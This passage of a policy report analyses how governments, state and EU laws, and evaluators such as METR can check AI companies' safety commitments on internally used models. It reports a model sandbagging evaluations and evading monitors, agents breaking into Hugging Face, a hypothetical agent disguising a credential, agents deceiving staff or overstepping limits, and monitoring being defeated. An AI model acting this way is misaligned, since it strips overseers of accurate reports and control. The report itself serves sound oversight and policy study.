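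Staff may have been using a model for months by the time the outside review appears. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer first approve the report, then send it to the board and the Trust. Outside reviewers get it within a week of that and have 30 days to comment, so their assessment may appear 37 days after the board received the report. Anthropic hopes eventually to finish the outside review before the board and the Trust consider the report.

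Anthropic has reported missing at least one deadline. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a set of evaluations three days after the three-month interval in its policy had ended. It said that the extra time had improved the evaluations, and it extended the interval to six months. Outsiders learned of the delay only because Anthropic checked its own records and published the result.

OpenAI promises to publish test results and its reasoning for "major deployments", a term that may not include internal ones. It will use available outside testers when it thinks a deployment warrants them. Under the OpenAI Governance Framework, it also checks every six months whether to update the formal report on each of its most capable models. OpenAI can skip the update if the model's abilities haven't materially changed or if it plans to release a stronger model within a month. For models subject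 to the EU's AI Act, it may also have to update the report if the way it has built a model into its own systems materially increases the risk. This is one of the few reporting triggers in OpenAI's frameworks that could depend directly on internal use.

In September OpenAI introduced a process for staff to report safety incidents, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Any employee can now propose that the company make an incident public, and if people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. OpenAI has also started bringing in outside assessors, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first.

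### The main commitments by kind

| Kind | What the company does | Trigger | Deadline | Who decides | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing capability | OpenAI tests the model | Planned release, or an internal agent that is a substantial advance | Before deployment | Safety Advisory Group, then leadership | Firm |
| Safeguards during development | OpenAI adds safeguards, and halts development until it has specified them | Critical capability | During development | Leadership, advised by the group | Firm |
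| Safeguards during development | Anthropic delays development until it has a strong safety argument | A highly capable model and a clear lead | Until it has the argument or loses the lead | Anthropic | Firm, but depends on competitors |
| Monitoring | OpenAI monitors training and evaluations with tools | A model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Alert within 30 minutes; pause after 30 more if in doubt | Safety, security and research teams | Current rule; times are targets |
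| Monitoring | Anthropic logs and analyses critical AI development | Listed under automated research | None | Anthropic | Plan |
| Security of weights | OpenAI applies its High security controls | High capability | During development | Leadership, advised by the group | Firm |
| Security of weights | Anthropic maintains ASL-3 security or better | Significant help with chemical or biological weapons | Continuous | Anthropic | Firm, details may change |
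| Limits on internal use | OpenAI tests alignment and ease of monitoring | Move from isolated research to ordinary staff use | Before the move | OpenAI, through a safety review | Current rule |
| Limits on internal use | Anthropic holds off capabilities research | Each new frontier model | 14 days | Anthropic | Experiment |
| Reporting | Anthropic publishes a risk analysis | An internal model with significantly greater risks | 30 days after the determination | Anthropic | Firm |
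| Review | Anthropic gets an outside review | A highly capable model and a significantly redacted report | Comments requested within 30 days of receipt | Anthropic's leaders, its board or the Trust can judge a report significantly redacted | Firm |
| Reporting | OpenAI considers updating its model report | Its most capable models within the Governance Framework | Every six months | OpenAI | Firm, with exceptions |

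## Deciding which commitments no government test can check

Most of these commitments concern what a company does, but government testers usually get only a model. Four checks help determine whether a test could confirm that a company kept a particular promise.

### The four checks

1. Does a government tester have the relevant model?
2. Did the tester get it before the commitment started to apply?
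3. Is the promise about the model itself, or about the company's systems and conduct?
4. Could the tester report a breach to anyone?

Access to the release candidate isn't always enough, because the relevant model may be an early snapshot or a variant that only staff use. There may also be models the tester doesn't know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) separates two tasks for anyone enforcing rules on AI: confirming that declared uses of large-scale computing comply, and confirming that there are no undeclared uses. CAISI and AISI can examine the models that developers hand over, but they have no publicly known way to confirm that there are no others.

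Whether a test happens early enough depends on when the promise takes effect. A tester who receives a model three weeks before release has it early enough to check a promise about release, but too late to check one that applies during training or from the first day of staff use.

A promise is about the model if it concerns something that would go with the model if it were copied to another company, such as its skill at hacking or any tendency to deceive its users. Staff permissions, monitoring, locked server rooms and waiting periods would stay with the first company, so tests of the model can't show whether they exist.

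A tester who finds a breach may have few people to tell. NIST describes CAISI's agreements as driving "voluntary product improvements", which suggests that the developer hears first. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), CAISI has had to pause its public reports, and its informal reporting to a White House office has raised concerns about its independence. The White House could therefore learn of a breach that the public never hears about. AISI publishes more, although it shares many results only with government and the companies. Neither tester has a publicly known power to make a developer keep a voluntary promise.

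Asking first whether a commitment is about the model saves time, because if it isn't, earlier or wider access to the model won't help anyone check it.

### The six kinds of commitment compared

The ratings below are this report's own analysis of public documents. "Reached" would mean a tester could check the whole commitment, and "partly reached" means a test could confirm or cast doubt on some of it. "Not reached" means no public document shows that a tester could do even that. The American column covers CAISI's agreements and what is known about the White House framework.

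| Kind of commitment | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing capability | Partly reached. CAISI has tested unreleased models for national security risks, but developers choose which models to submit. | Partly reached. AISI has tested pre-release snapshots and also studies autonomous behaviour, but it depends on developers for access. |
| Safeguards during development | Partly reached. A cyber test can show that safeguards are due, but not that the company has them. | Partly reached. AISI can also test how the model behaves, but not the company's sandboxes or whether work stopped. |
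| Monitoring | Not reached. There is no public sign that CAISI sees developers' logs. | Not reached. AISI's simulations leave out the company's own monitoring. |
| Security of weights | Not reached. A test shows what a thief could do with the model, not how hard it is to steal. | Not reached. Anthropic has shared some security information, but for research on misuse, not theft. |
| Limits on internal use | Not reached. No known term requires a developer to tell CAISI when staff start using a model. | Partly reached. A sabotage test can cast doubt on a decision to let staff use a model, but can't show when they started. |
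| Reporting and review | Not reached. Anthropic's deadline for internal models depends on sabotage and automated research, which are outside CAISI's stated focus. | Partly reached. AISI can compare its results with a published risk report, but can't tell when the deadline began. |

Government tests do not fully check any kind of commitment. They come closest with commitments to assess capabilities, particularly when the threshold concerns cyber capabilities and the model is about to be released. Britain does slightly better in the table because AISI tests whether models would sabotage research, a central worry about internal use. The table does not measure influence, and the American government has much more influence over American companies than Britain does.

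### A capability assessment of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra, which was still unreleased, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known software flaws into attacks. Because some of those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and operating system. It found previously unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks, including one that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer.

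A government tester could repeat much of this work, because hacking ability is a property of the model. AISI had a version of Astra before release, and its results reached the public through the system card, which OpenAI controlled. AISI was early enough to check the promise to assess a model before releasing it. But OpenAI's framework also covers significant agents that only staff use. If Astra's work as an internal coding agent counted as a separate deployment, the assessment was due before that work began, and AISI may have been too late to check it.

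It is easier to confirm that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one. One successful attack on a hardened browser is strong evidence that the model has the ability. A failed attempt might mean that the model lacks it, or that the testers had too little time, used poor tools or had a model that was holding back. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection when researchers pushed it to evade the monitors. The company's framework suggests either finding a way to draw out the model's full ability or assuming a cautious upper limit. A short test is least able to confirm that a model is below a threshold, yet a company that reaches this conclusion usually needs fewer safeguards.

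The result also depends on the threshold. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement by speeding up the company's research fivefold for several months, so that an advance like the one from o1 to o3 might take only four weeks. Testers could give the model research tasks, but they would need OpenAI's records to measure how fast the company's research was going. A government test could therefore check the cyber assessment reasonably well and the self-improvement assessment only in part, although both are in the same framework.

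### Safeguards while Astra was in development

OpenAI's requirement for safeguards during development arguably applied to Astra from 7 August, when the company could no longer rule out Critical cyber capability. AISI probably got access between then and the release on 3 September, so the access came up to 27 days late. OpenAI could have avoided the delay by giving AISI the model sooner.

The other difficulty is that only some of the safeguards are part of the model. OpenAI's framework lists five claims that the company might make to show that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm:

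- the model can't carry out the harmful task by itself
- it applies human values reliably, even in new situations
- it understands and follows instructions that rule out the harm
- people and other AI systems watch what it does and can stop it
- the surrounding system doesn't give it the access it would need

A government tester with access to the model could examine the first three claims. In AISI's tests of Astra, more explicit instructions nearly eliminated out-of-scope actions, which is relevant to the claim about following instructions. The last two claims are about OpenAI's own systems, so a tester would have to inspect or attack those systems.

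Checking OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards would take a lot of work. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused research jobs in which its frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided one by one which could safely resume. Many were still paused on 18 August. To check a halt like this, an inspector would need a full list of the jobs, their start and stop times, and the security settings in force. Testing Astra would not reveal whether OpenAI had kept a forbidden job running, because the model would perform the same way in either case.

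Government officials could check whether OpenAI had "specified" its safeguards by reading its Safeguards Report, if OpenAI shared it. The framework calls for this report to set out how severe harm could happen, how well each safeguard works and what risk remains. Officials could compare the report's claims about the model with their own test results, but they would have to trust its description of the company's systems.

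A tester might find that Astra was more dangerous than OpenAI had said, and could tell the company and its own government. But no known arrangement would let the tester learn that a paused job had continued, so it could not report this.

### Anthropic's internal logs

No test of a model can check whether Anthropic carries out its plan to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs. Even if Anthropic gave AISI every model snapshot on the day it was made, AISI still wouldn't know whether the logs were complete or whether anyone had followed up on what they contained.

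An inspector with access to the company could check whether the logs are complete. One method would be to pick computing jobs at random from another record, such as the system that allocates computer time, and look for them in the logs. If 2% of jobs were missing from the logs, a random sample of 100 would have about an 87% chance of including at least one missing job (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). The inspector could also plant harmless violations to see whether the AI noticed them, and ask engineers whether they used any tools that left no trace. The sampling only works if the other record is complete, so the inspector would still have to look for undeclared activity.

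The logs might also be unreliable. Anthropic warns that once AI systems can automate research, they may produce much of the evidence about their own safety and be able to manipulate it. It recommends that developers thoroughly consider whether this has happened. This concern would apply to logs that one AI system helps create and another searches.

Anthropic plans to publish the status of the logging and any noteworthy findings in its risk reports, with review by at least one outside expert. Under its review procedure, the expert receives the report and perhaps answers to follow-up questions, but isn't guaranteed access to the logs. Anthropic also says it will report any Roadmap goals it fails to meet, but it judges for itself whether it has met them. In April 2026, it announced that it had completed one such goal, an internal report on how different data retention policies could improve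 its safeguards. Because the report is internal, outsiders have little besides the announcement to help them check whether the goal was met.

Employees are better placed than a government tester to notice a gap in the logs. Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, and staff can report violations of the policy anonymously. If Anthropic confirms a reported violation that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly tell the board and "may" tell the public. But the logging plan has no deadline, so an employee who found that the logs didn't yet exist might have no violation to report.

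### Late tests and missing records

Government testers could check several more commitments if they had earlier access. If AISI had received the early version of Mythos Preview before Anthropic's staff did, it could have looked for reckless behaviour before the model started real work. A tester could also run its own evaluation alongside the "blocking" one that OpenAI requires before internal use, and compare the results.

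Other commitments need evidence that testing a model can't provide, however early the tester gets access. To check that Anthropic's researchers waited 14 days before using a model for capabilities research, an outsider would need access logs and probably interviews, because the logs might not show what each request was for. To check the security of model weights, someone would have to visit the company or try to break in. Only records of Anthropic's internal decisions can show when its 30-day period for publishing a risk analysis began.

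Monitoring falls between the two groups. A company could give testers a copy of its monitoring software along with the model. OpenAI found that Astra sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors when asked to carry out certain sabotage tasks, and a government tester could repeat that experiment. The result would show how well the monitors work, but not whether OpenAI runs them on everything it has promised to monitor.

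Companies have started to let private assessors see more. The protocols for OpenAI's first embedded assessments include a secure on-site workspace and discussions with employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the project but argued that it fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged in September.

A wider effort began when six companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explained in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that its commitments are voluntary. The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, but Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Auditors could examine records that a model test does not cover, if their contracts allow it.

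### Disagreements about what outsiders can verify

Published papers on verification differ on what should count as evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores what companies have written. It gave one framework 0% for third-party verification of its deployment safeguards, because the company said only that it "may" give unredacted documents to qualified outside testers or government agencies. These scores are useful for comparing promises, but they can't show what companies do in practice. A company with a weak framework might give testers much more access than one with an excellent framework.

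*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets a higher standard. It considers assessments based on public information valuable but insufficient, and calls for auditors to have deep, secure access to non-public information. It also warns that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use such information. On this view, even a rating of "partly reached" may be too generous, since the developer decides which model the tester gets and when.

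*Frontier AI Auditing* also calls for clear standards for auditors to apply. Some commitments are too vague for anyone to verify, a problem that the four checks can miss. For example, an auditor with all of OpenAI's logs might still be unable to decide whether the company's rule on "large-scale" internal deployment applied.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* is more optimistic about verification. It proposes technology that would let a developer prove that it had used its computers as declared, without revealing sensitive information such as model weights. If this technology worked, it would be well suited to checking a promise to halt a training run, which is largely a claim about computer use. It would be less useful for checking a promise about employees' intentions, such as a promise to wait before doing capabilities research.

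### Mistakes that lead to the wrong answer

"Pre-deployment" testing usually means testing before public release, and staff may have been using the model for months by then. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one AI company said that all its external safety tests on scheming, cyber-attacks and situational awareness (what a model knows about its own circumstances) had come before broad internal deployment. Another said it had completed its external tests afterwards, a difference that readers could not learn from the phrase "pre-deployment testing" alone.

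A model can also be unreleased without being in internal use. One in what OpenAI treats as the research stage, for example, may never have done ordinary work for staff. Before counting one of CAISI's tests of unreleased models as evidence about an internal-use commitment, one would need to know the date staff started using the model.

AISI found no unprompted sabotage by Mythos Preview in its simulations, but this does not establish that the model was safe inside Anthropic. OpenAI concluded from its own experience with a long-running model that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". A good result in a simulation is some evidence about the model, but no evidence that the company monitors how its staff use it.

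A lack of public evidence doesn't prove that testers lack access. CAISI's agreements and the White House framework remain unpublished, and the NSA may see more than public documents show. If the framework's reported limits on employees' access also cover the developer's own staff, the American ratings for monitoring and for limits on internal use would have to change.

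## What the law requires developers to tell governments about internal use

A government that never tests a model may still learn about it from reports that its developer must make by law. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all require such reports, and their laws all cover internal use to some extent. Regulators mostly receive the company's own account, although Illinois will require an independent audit and the EU can demand more.

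| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | In force since January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Registration from 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency; incident reports also go to the attorney general | The European Commission's AI Office |
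| Regular information on internal use | Risk summaries every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | The same, but the office must agree to a different schedule | The same as New York | No regular summaries; developers must give notice of the most advanced models while developing them |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Set by the Code of Practice for companies that sign it |
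| Independent check | None required | None required | Annual audit | The AI Office can demand information and access to models |

### The developers and models that the states cover

The three states' laws share most of their definitions. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. If a company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then uses another 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the model is covered even if the company only uses it internally. An equally capable model whose training stayed below the threshold would not be covered.

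Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An earlier version of California's bill set this figure at $100 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. A revenue test is poorly suited to internal use, because a well-funded company that used all its models only internally might sell very little and would then have no duty to report on how it used them.

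All three states define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and they exclude access given mainly for evaluation. Developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model, so they don't need one to use a model internally or to give it to CAISI for evaluation. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts in 2025 and found that "deploy" could usually be read more broadly than public release. The state definitions leave little room for that reading, so coverage of internal use depends on separate provisions.

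A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has a similar limitation. It defines "deploy" as releasing a model or giving access to it "outside the custody of the developer". Kwon and Casper point out that the bill would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. But it would enforce this by prohibiting deployment, which would not deter a company that intends to use the model only internally.

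### California's SB 53

*California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, defined as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The definition covers risks from developing, storing and using a model, as well as from releasing it.

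The framework must describe how the company manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also cover the security of unreleased weights and explain how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally".

California sets no minimum standard for these procedures, so a company could lawfully describe weak ones. But the company must follow what it publishes, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This makes some otherwise voluntary commitments enforceable. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company meets California's requirements, is probably binding. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models for capabilities research may not be, because Dario Amodei announced it in an essay. A company can also weaken its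 framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The law doesn't define "extensively". Kwon and Casper note that the word could refer to how long staff use a model, how much they use it, how closely they connect it to other systems or how far they rely on its work. Whether Internal Model 1 is used "extensively" could depend on whether a regulator counts users or agents, as with OpenAI's undefined term "large-scale".

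SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a quarterly summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer can choose another reasonable schedule without the office's agreement, as long as it informs the office in writing. The law doesn't expressly give the office power to demand the full assessment, inspect the company's logs or test the model. The attorney general might obtain such records in a lawsuit, but would need grounds to bring one.

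The public can't see the summaries, because they are exempt from California's public records law. It is unclear whether the office could share them with CAISI. SB 53 expressly allows state officials to send incident reports and employees' reports to the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries.

The summaries may still be more reliable than an ordinary company statement. The law prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework, unless the claims were reasonable and made in good faith. This prohibition also covers system cards and blog posts, which makes the public evidence on internal use somewhat more trustworthy.

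#### Incidents and whistleblowers

A developer has 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident", and must note whether it involved internal use. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Four kinds of incident count:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury
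- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to elicit such deception

The Hugging Face break-in might not have met this definition. There is no public evidence that it injured anyone or did damage on the scale of a catastrophe, so it would have had to fall under the last category. OpenAI could have argued that its agents broke rules without deceiving anyone, or that the risk of catastrophe had not materially increased. The duty therefore leaves out many of the failures that would be most useful as early warnings.

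Employees can report some of what the definition misses. SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable colleague if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

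If an employee shows that making a report contributed to their punishment, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Engineers who use an internal model all day might notice a gap in its monitoring, but they may not count as covered employees. In that case, they would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### New York's RAISE Act

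New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, follows California's law on frameworks, internal-use summaries and the definition of an incident, and also leaves "extensively" undefined.

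New York also requires large developers to register. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and the people whom officials can contact. It doesn't list the company's models, so officials may still not know which internally used models to ask about.

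Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it did, so a company can't postpone its report by delaying a formal conclusion. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act has no whistleblower protections of its own.

New York's office can do more with an internal-use summary than California's can. It can pass summaries to other government bodies, so CAISI could in principle learn about an unreleased model this way and ask the developer for access. The office can also make rules and consider additional reporting requirements. Large developers pay its operating costs, which might help it afford technical staff.

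The law applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". A few engineers using an internal model from a Manhattan office would probably be enough to bring the model under the law. If all the servers and staff working with a model were in California, New York would have little claim to information about it.

### Independent audits in Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) goes further by requiring large developers, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with its rules on frameworks, transparency and internal-use summaries. Because the Act requires developers to follow their own frameworks, the auditor must consider whether the company did what it promised about internal use. California dropped a similar plan, for audits from 2030, before SB 53 passed.

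The auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company published. If the company promised to monitor its internal agents, those materials could include monitoring records and staff permissions. The company and the auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the audit's result. But the company chooses the auditor, can require it to work on company premises, and can restrict its note-taking and copying.

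The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. State officials can ask for access to the report, but their copy may also be redacted for reasons such as trade secrets and security. The auditor may therefore see evidence that the company broke a promise, without the public or the state seeing all of that evidence.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require audits. California's SB 53 already requires an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates, although the law firm presents Illinois's channel as an improvement on California's law.

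### Whether the EU AI Act covers internal use

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems and also the general-purpose models on which many of them run. Lawyers disagree about how far it covers a model that only the developer's staff use. Kwon and Casper argue that it covers most such models once they are doing real work. Their argument combines several provisions:

1. Under Article 3(11), "putting into service" includes supplying an AI system "for own use". A developer that gives its staff in the EU a coding agent has therefore put a system into service.
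2. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development, but only before a system goes on the market or into service. Once staff rely on the agent for work, that period is over.
3. Article 2(6) exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think that this covers, for example, a model made to study deception, but not one that speeds up commercial development.
4. The duties for general-purpose models depend on "placing on the market", which seems to exclude internal models. But Recital 97 provides that when a company builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market".

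The last step is the weakest because it relies on a recital, which helps courts interpret a law but doesn't create duties by itself. Recital 97 also contains an exception for a company's own model used in purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could claim this exception for an internal research agent. Regulators could reply that the agent is essential to the company's next product, and that under the same recital, models with systemic risk (the most powerful ones) should always remain subject to the relevant obligations.

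The dispute became practical after AI agents escaped from tests during the summer of 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers thought the research exemption put testing outside the Act. Legal experts in Soares (2026), *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, also questioned how far the EU's powers extend. These doubts are compatible with Kwon and Casper's argument, which concerns models that staff use for work, whereas OpenAI was evaluating its models when they broke into Hugging Face. A model that helps to train its successor is harder to classify, because its work is itself research and development.

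#### Why internal models may have no Model Report

Developers can use the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and to report serious incidents even if they never release the model. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act, in a story linked from its later article *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

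The most useful document under the Code is the Safety and Security Model Report, which gives detailed evaluation results and describes what a particular model can do. A company must submit this report when it places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for a model used only internally, regulators mainly receive the company's Safety and Security Framework, a high-level description of its procedures. Regulators could learn how the company assesses internal models in general, but not what any one of them can do.

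This conclusion is hard to reconcile with their reading of Recital 97. If building a model into an internal agent counts as placing it on the market, the company arguably owes a Model Report too. The AI Office could settle much of the practical uncertainty by stating which interpretation it will enforce.

### What the AI Office has demanded

The European Commission requires developers to notify it when they know that they are developing one of the most advanced models. The AI Office therefore gets notice that a model exists before its release, which CAISI and AISI have no publicly known right to receive. The notice doesn't necessarily show when the developer's staff start using the model or what they do with it.

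Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, require access to a model for evaluation and order a developer to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that information requests come first among these powers, and that a company can be fined for incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission prefers to start with informal "compliance dialogues".

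Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

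OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that received requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised by Constantin. Both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient. Virkkunen said in October that the requests dealt with "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". One topic was whether models run in environments that they can't break out of. Because the requests concern the companies' systems and conduct, the answers could bear directly on commitments that no model test can check.

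The answers are not public, and there is no public sign that the AI Office has demanded access to an internal model. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), so it probably couldn't investigate many models in depth. The office is at least paying attention to the subject. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the office gave an advisory forum a review of technical developments in November that covered incidents and the automation of AI research.

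### Three gaps in the laws

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper identified three gaps that could let internal models escape oversight. Legislators and regulators have since narrowed one of them considerably.

Illinois copied California's undefined phrase about extensive internal use, and the EU has not publicly settled which internal models its law covers. So developers still have considerable freedom to decide when an experiment has become regulated use.

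Another gap is that systems can change between assessments. The states rely on periodic summaries. The EU's Code is more responsive because it requires a company to update its Model Report if the model's abilities change materially, for example after it gains new tools. But the company decides what is material, and a series of small changes may never trigger an update. Illinois's auditors could examine those decisions afterwards, but only once a year.

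The information gap has narrowed the most. Kwon and Casper described a circular problem in which regulators need information to establish their authority over a model, but can't demand that information until they have established their authority. Registration in New York and Illinois will identify the companies, and the EU's notification rule can identify some of the models. The AI Office has begun to use its powers. Illinois will require audits, but California and New York don't require an independent check of whether a summary is accurate.

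### One model between two summaries

Suppose a large developer in California, with some staff in New York, uses an unreleased model for research in 2027. The developer sends both states a summary every 13 weeks. When it sends the first, the model can complete tasks that would take an engineer ten hours, and it can read the company's code but not change it. Staff fine-tune the model each week, and the length of task it can handle grows by 3% a week.

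| Week | Inside the company | What the states receive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Staff use the model with read-only access | First summary |
| 4 | The model gains permission to start training runs | Nothing |
| 7 | It disguises a credential to get past an automated check, and staff stop it | An incident report only if this materially increased catastrophic risk |
| 8 | Staff split it into two variants | Nothing |
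| 10 | The company reassesses one variant | Nothing yet |
| 13 | Weekly changes continue | Second summary, based on week 10 |

After 13 weeks, the model can handle tasks of about 14.7 hours (10 × 1.03¹³), an increase of 47%. If the company treats only a change of 10% or more as substantial, none of the weekly 3% increases qualifies. The second summary may report the increase up to week 10, but it could leave out the other variant and the disguised credential. The states would have no logs to compare it with.

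The summary is also slightly out of date when it arrives. If the company finished its assessment L weeks before sending the summary, the states' newest information is between L and L + 13 weeks old. Here L is 3, so that information will be 16 weeks old by the time the third summary is due.

If the EU's rules also covered this model and it had a Model Report, the company might have to update the report because of the model's new permission in week 4. The Code lists access to additional tools as an example of a material change. An Illinois auditor could later find the week 7 incident in the company's records and check whether staff had followed the framework. For an incident early in the year, that audit might come many months after the second summary.

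## Ways to give outsiders sight of internal models

Even where the law covers internal use, officials mostly learn about it from documents the developer writes. In early 2026, METR, an independent evaluator, examined the models themselves at four companies. Its work is the best evidence so far of what wider access could achieve.

### METR's pilot at four companies

The pilot covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also supplied non-public information about the models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly progress was speeding up. The timing was not tied to any release. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview eight days into the period, so an assessment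 like this could reach a model weeks before it leaves the company, if the company submits it.

METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

The agents were already doing significant engineering work. They could finish some projects that would take human experts days or weeks, mainly where the results were easy to check, but they were much weaker at strategy and stealth. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. The companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied. A METR researcher spent weeks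 inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents and defeated it with modest effort, although METR thought this would be very hard for current models.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

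The Hugging Face break-in happened about four months after the pilot period ended. OpenAI had started the agents itself, so it was not quite a rogue deployment.

METR acknowledged that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". A company could withdraw without the public knowing at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR disclosed that they had done so only if it considered the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions. METR left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. But the companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR called this an improvement on earlier arrangements.

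These terms probably helped persuade four competitors to take part. They also make the report less useful for checking a particular promise, because a reader who learns that monitoring varied in quality can't necessarily tell whose was weak.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In May 2026 METR published a review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests, so those tests could no longer show much about its abilities. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

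METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey covered only 16 people, its questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one, which matters more in a survey this small. The argument also did not account for the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before it could automate all of it.

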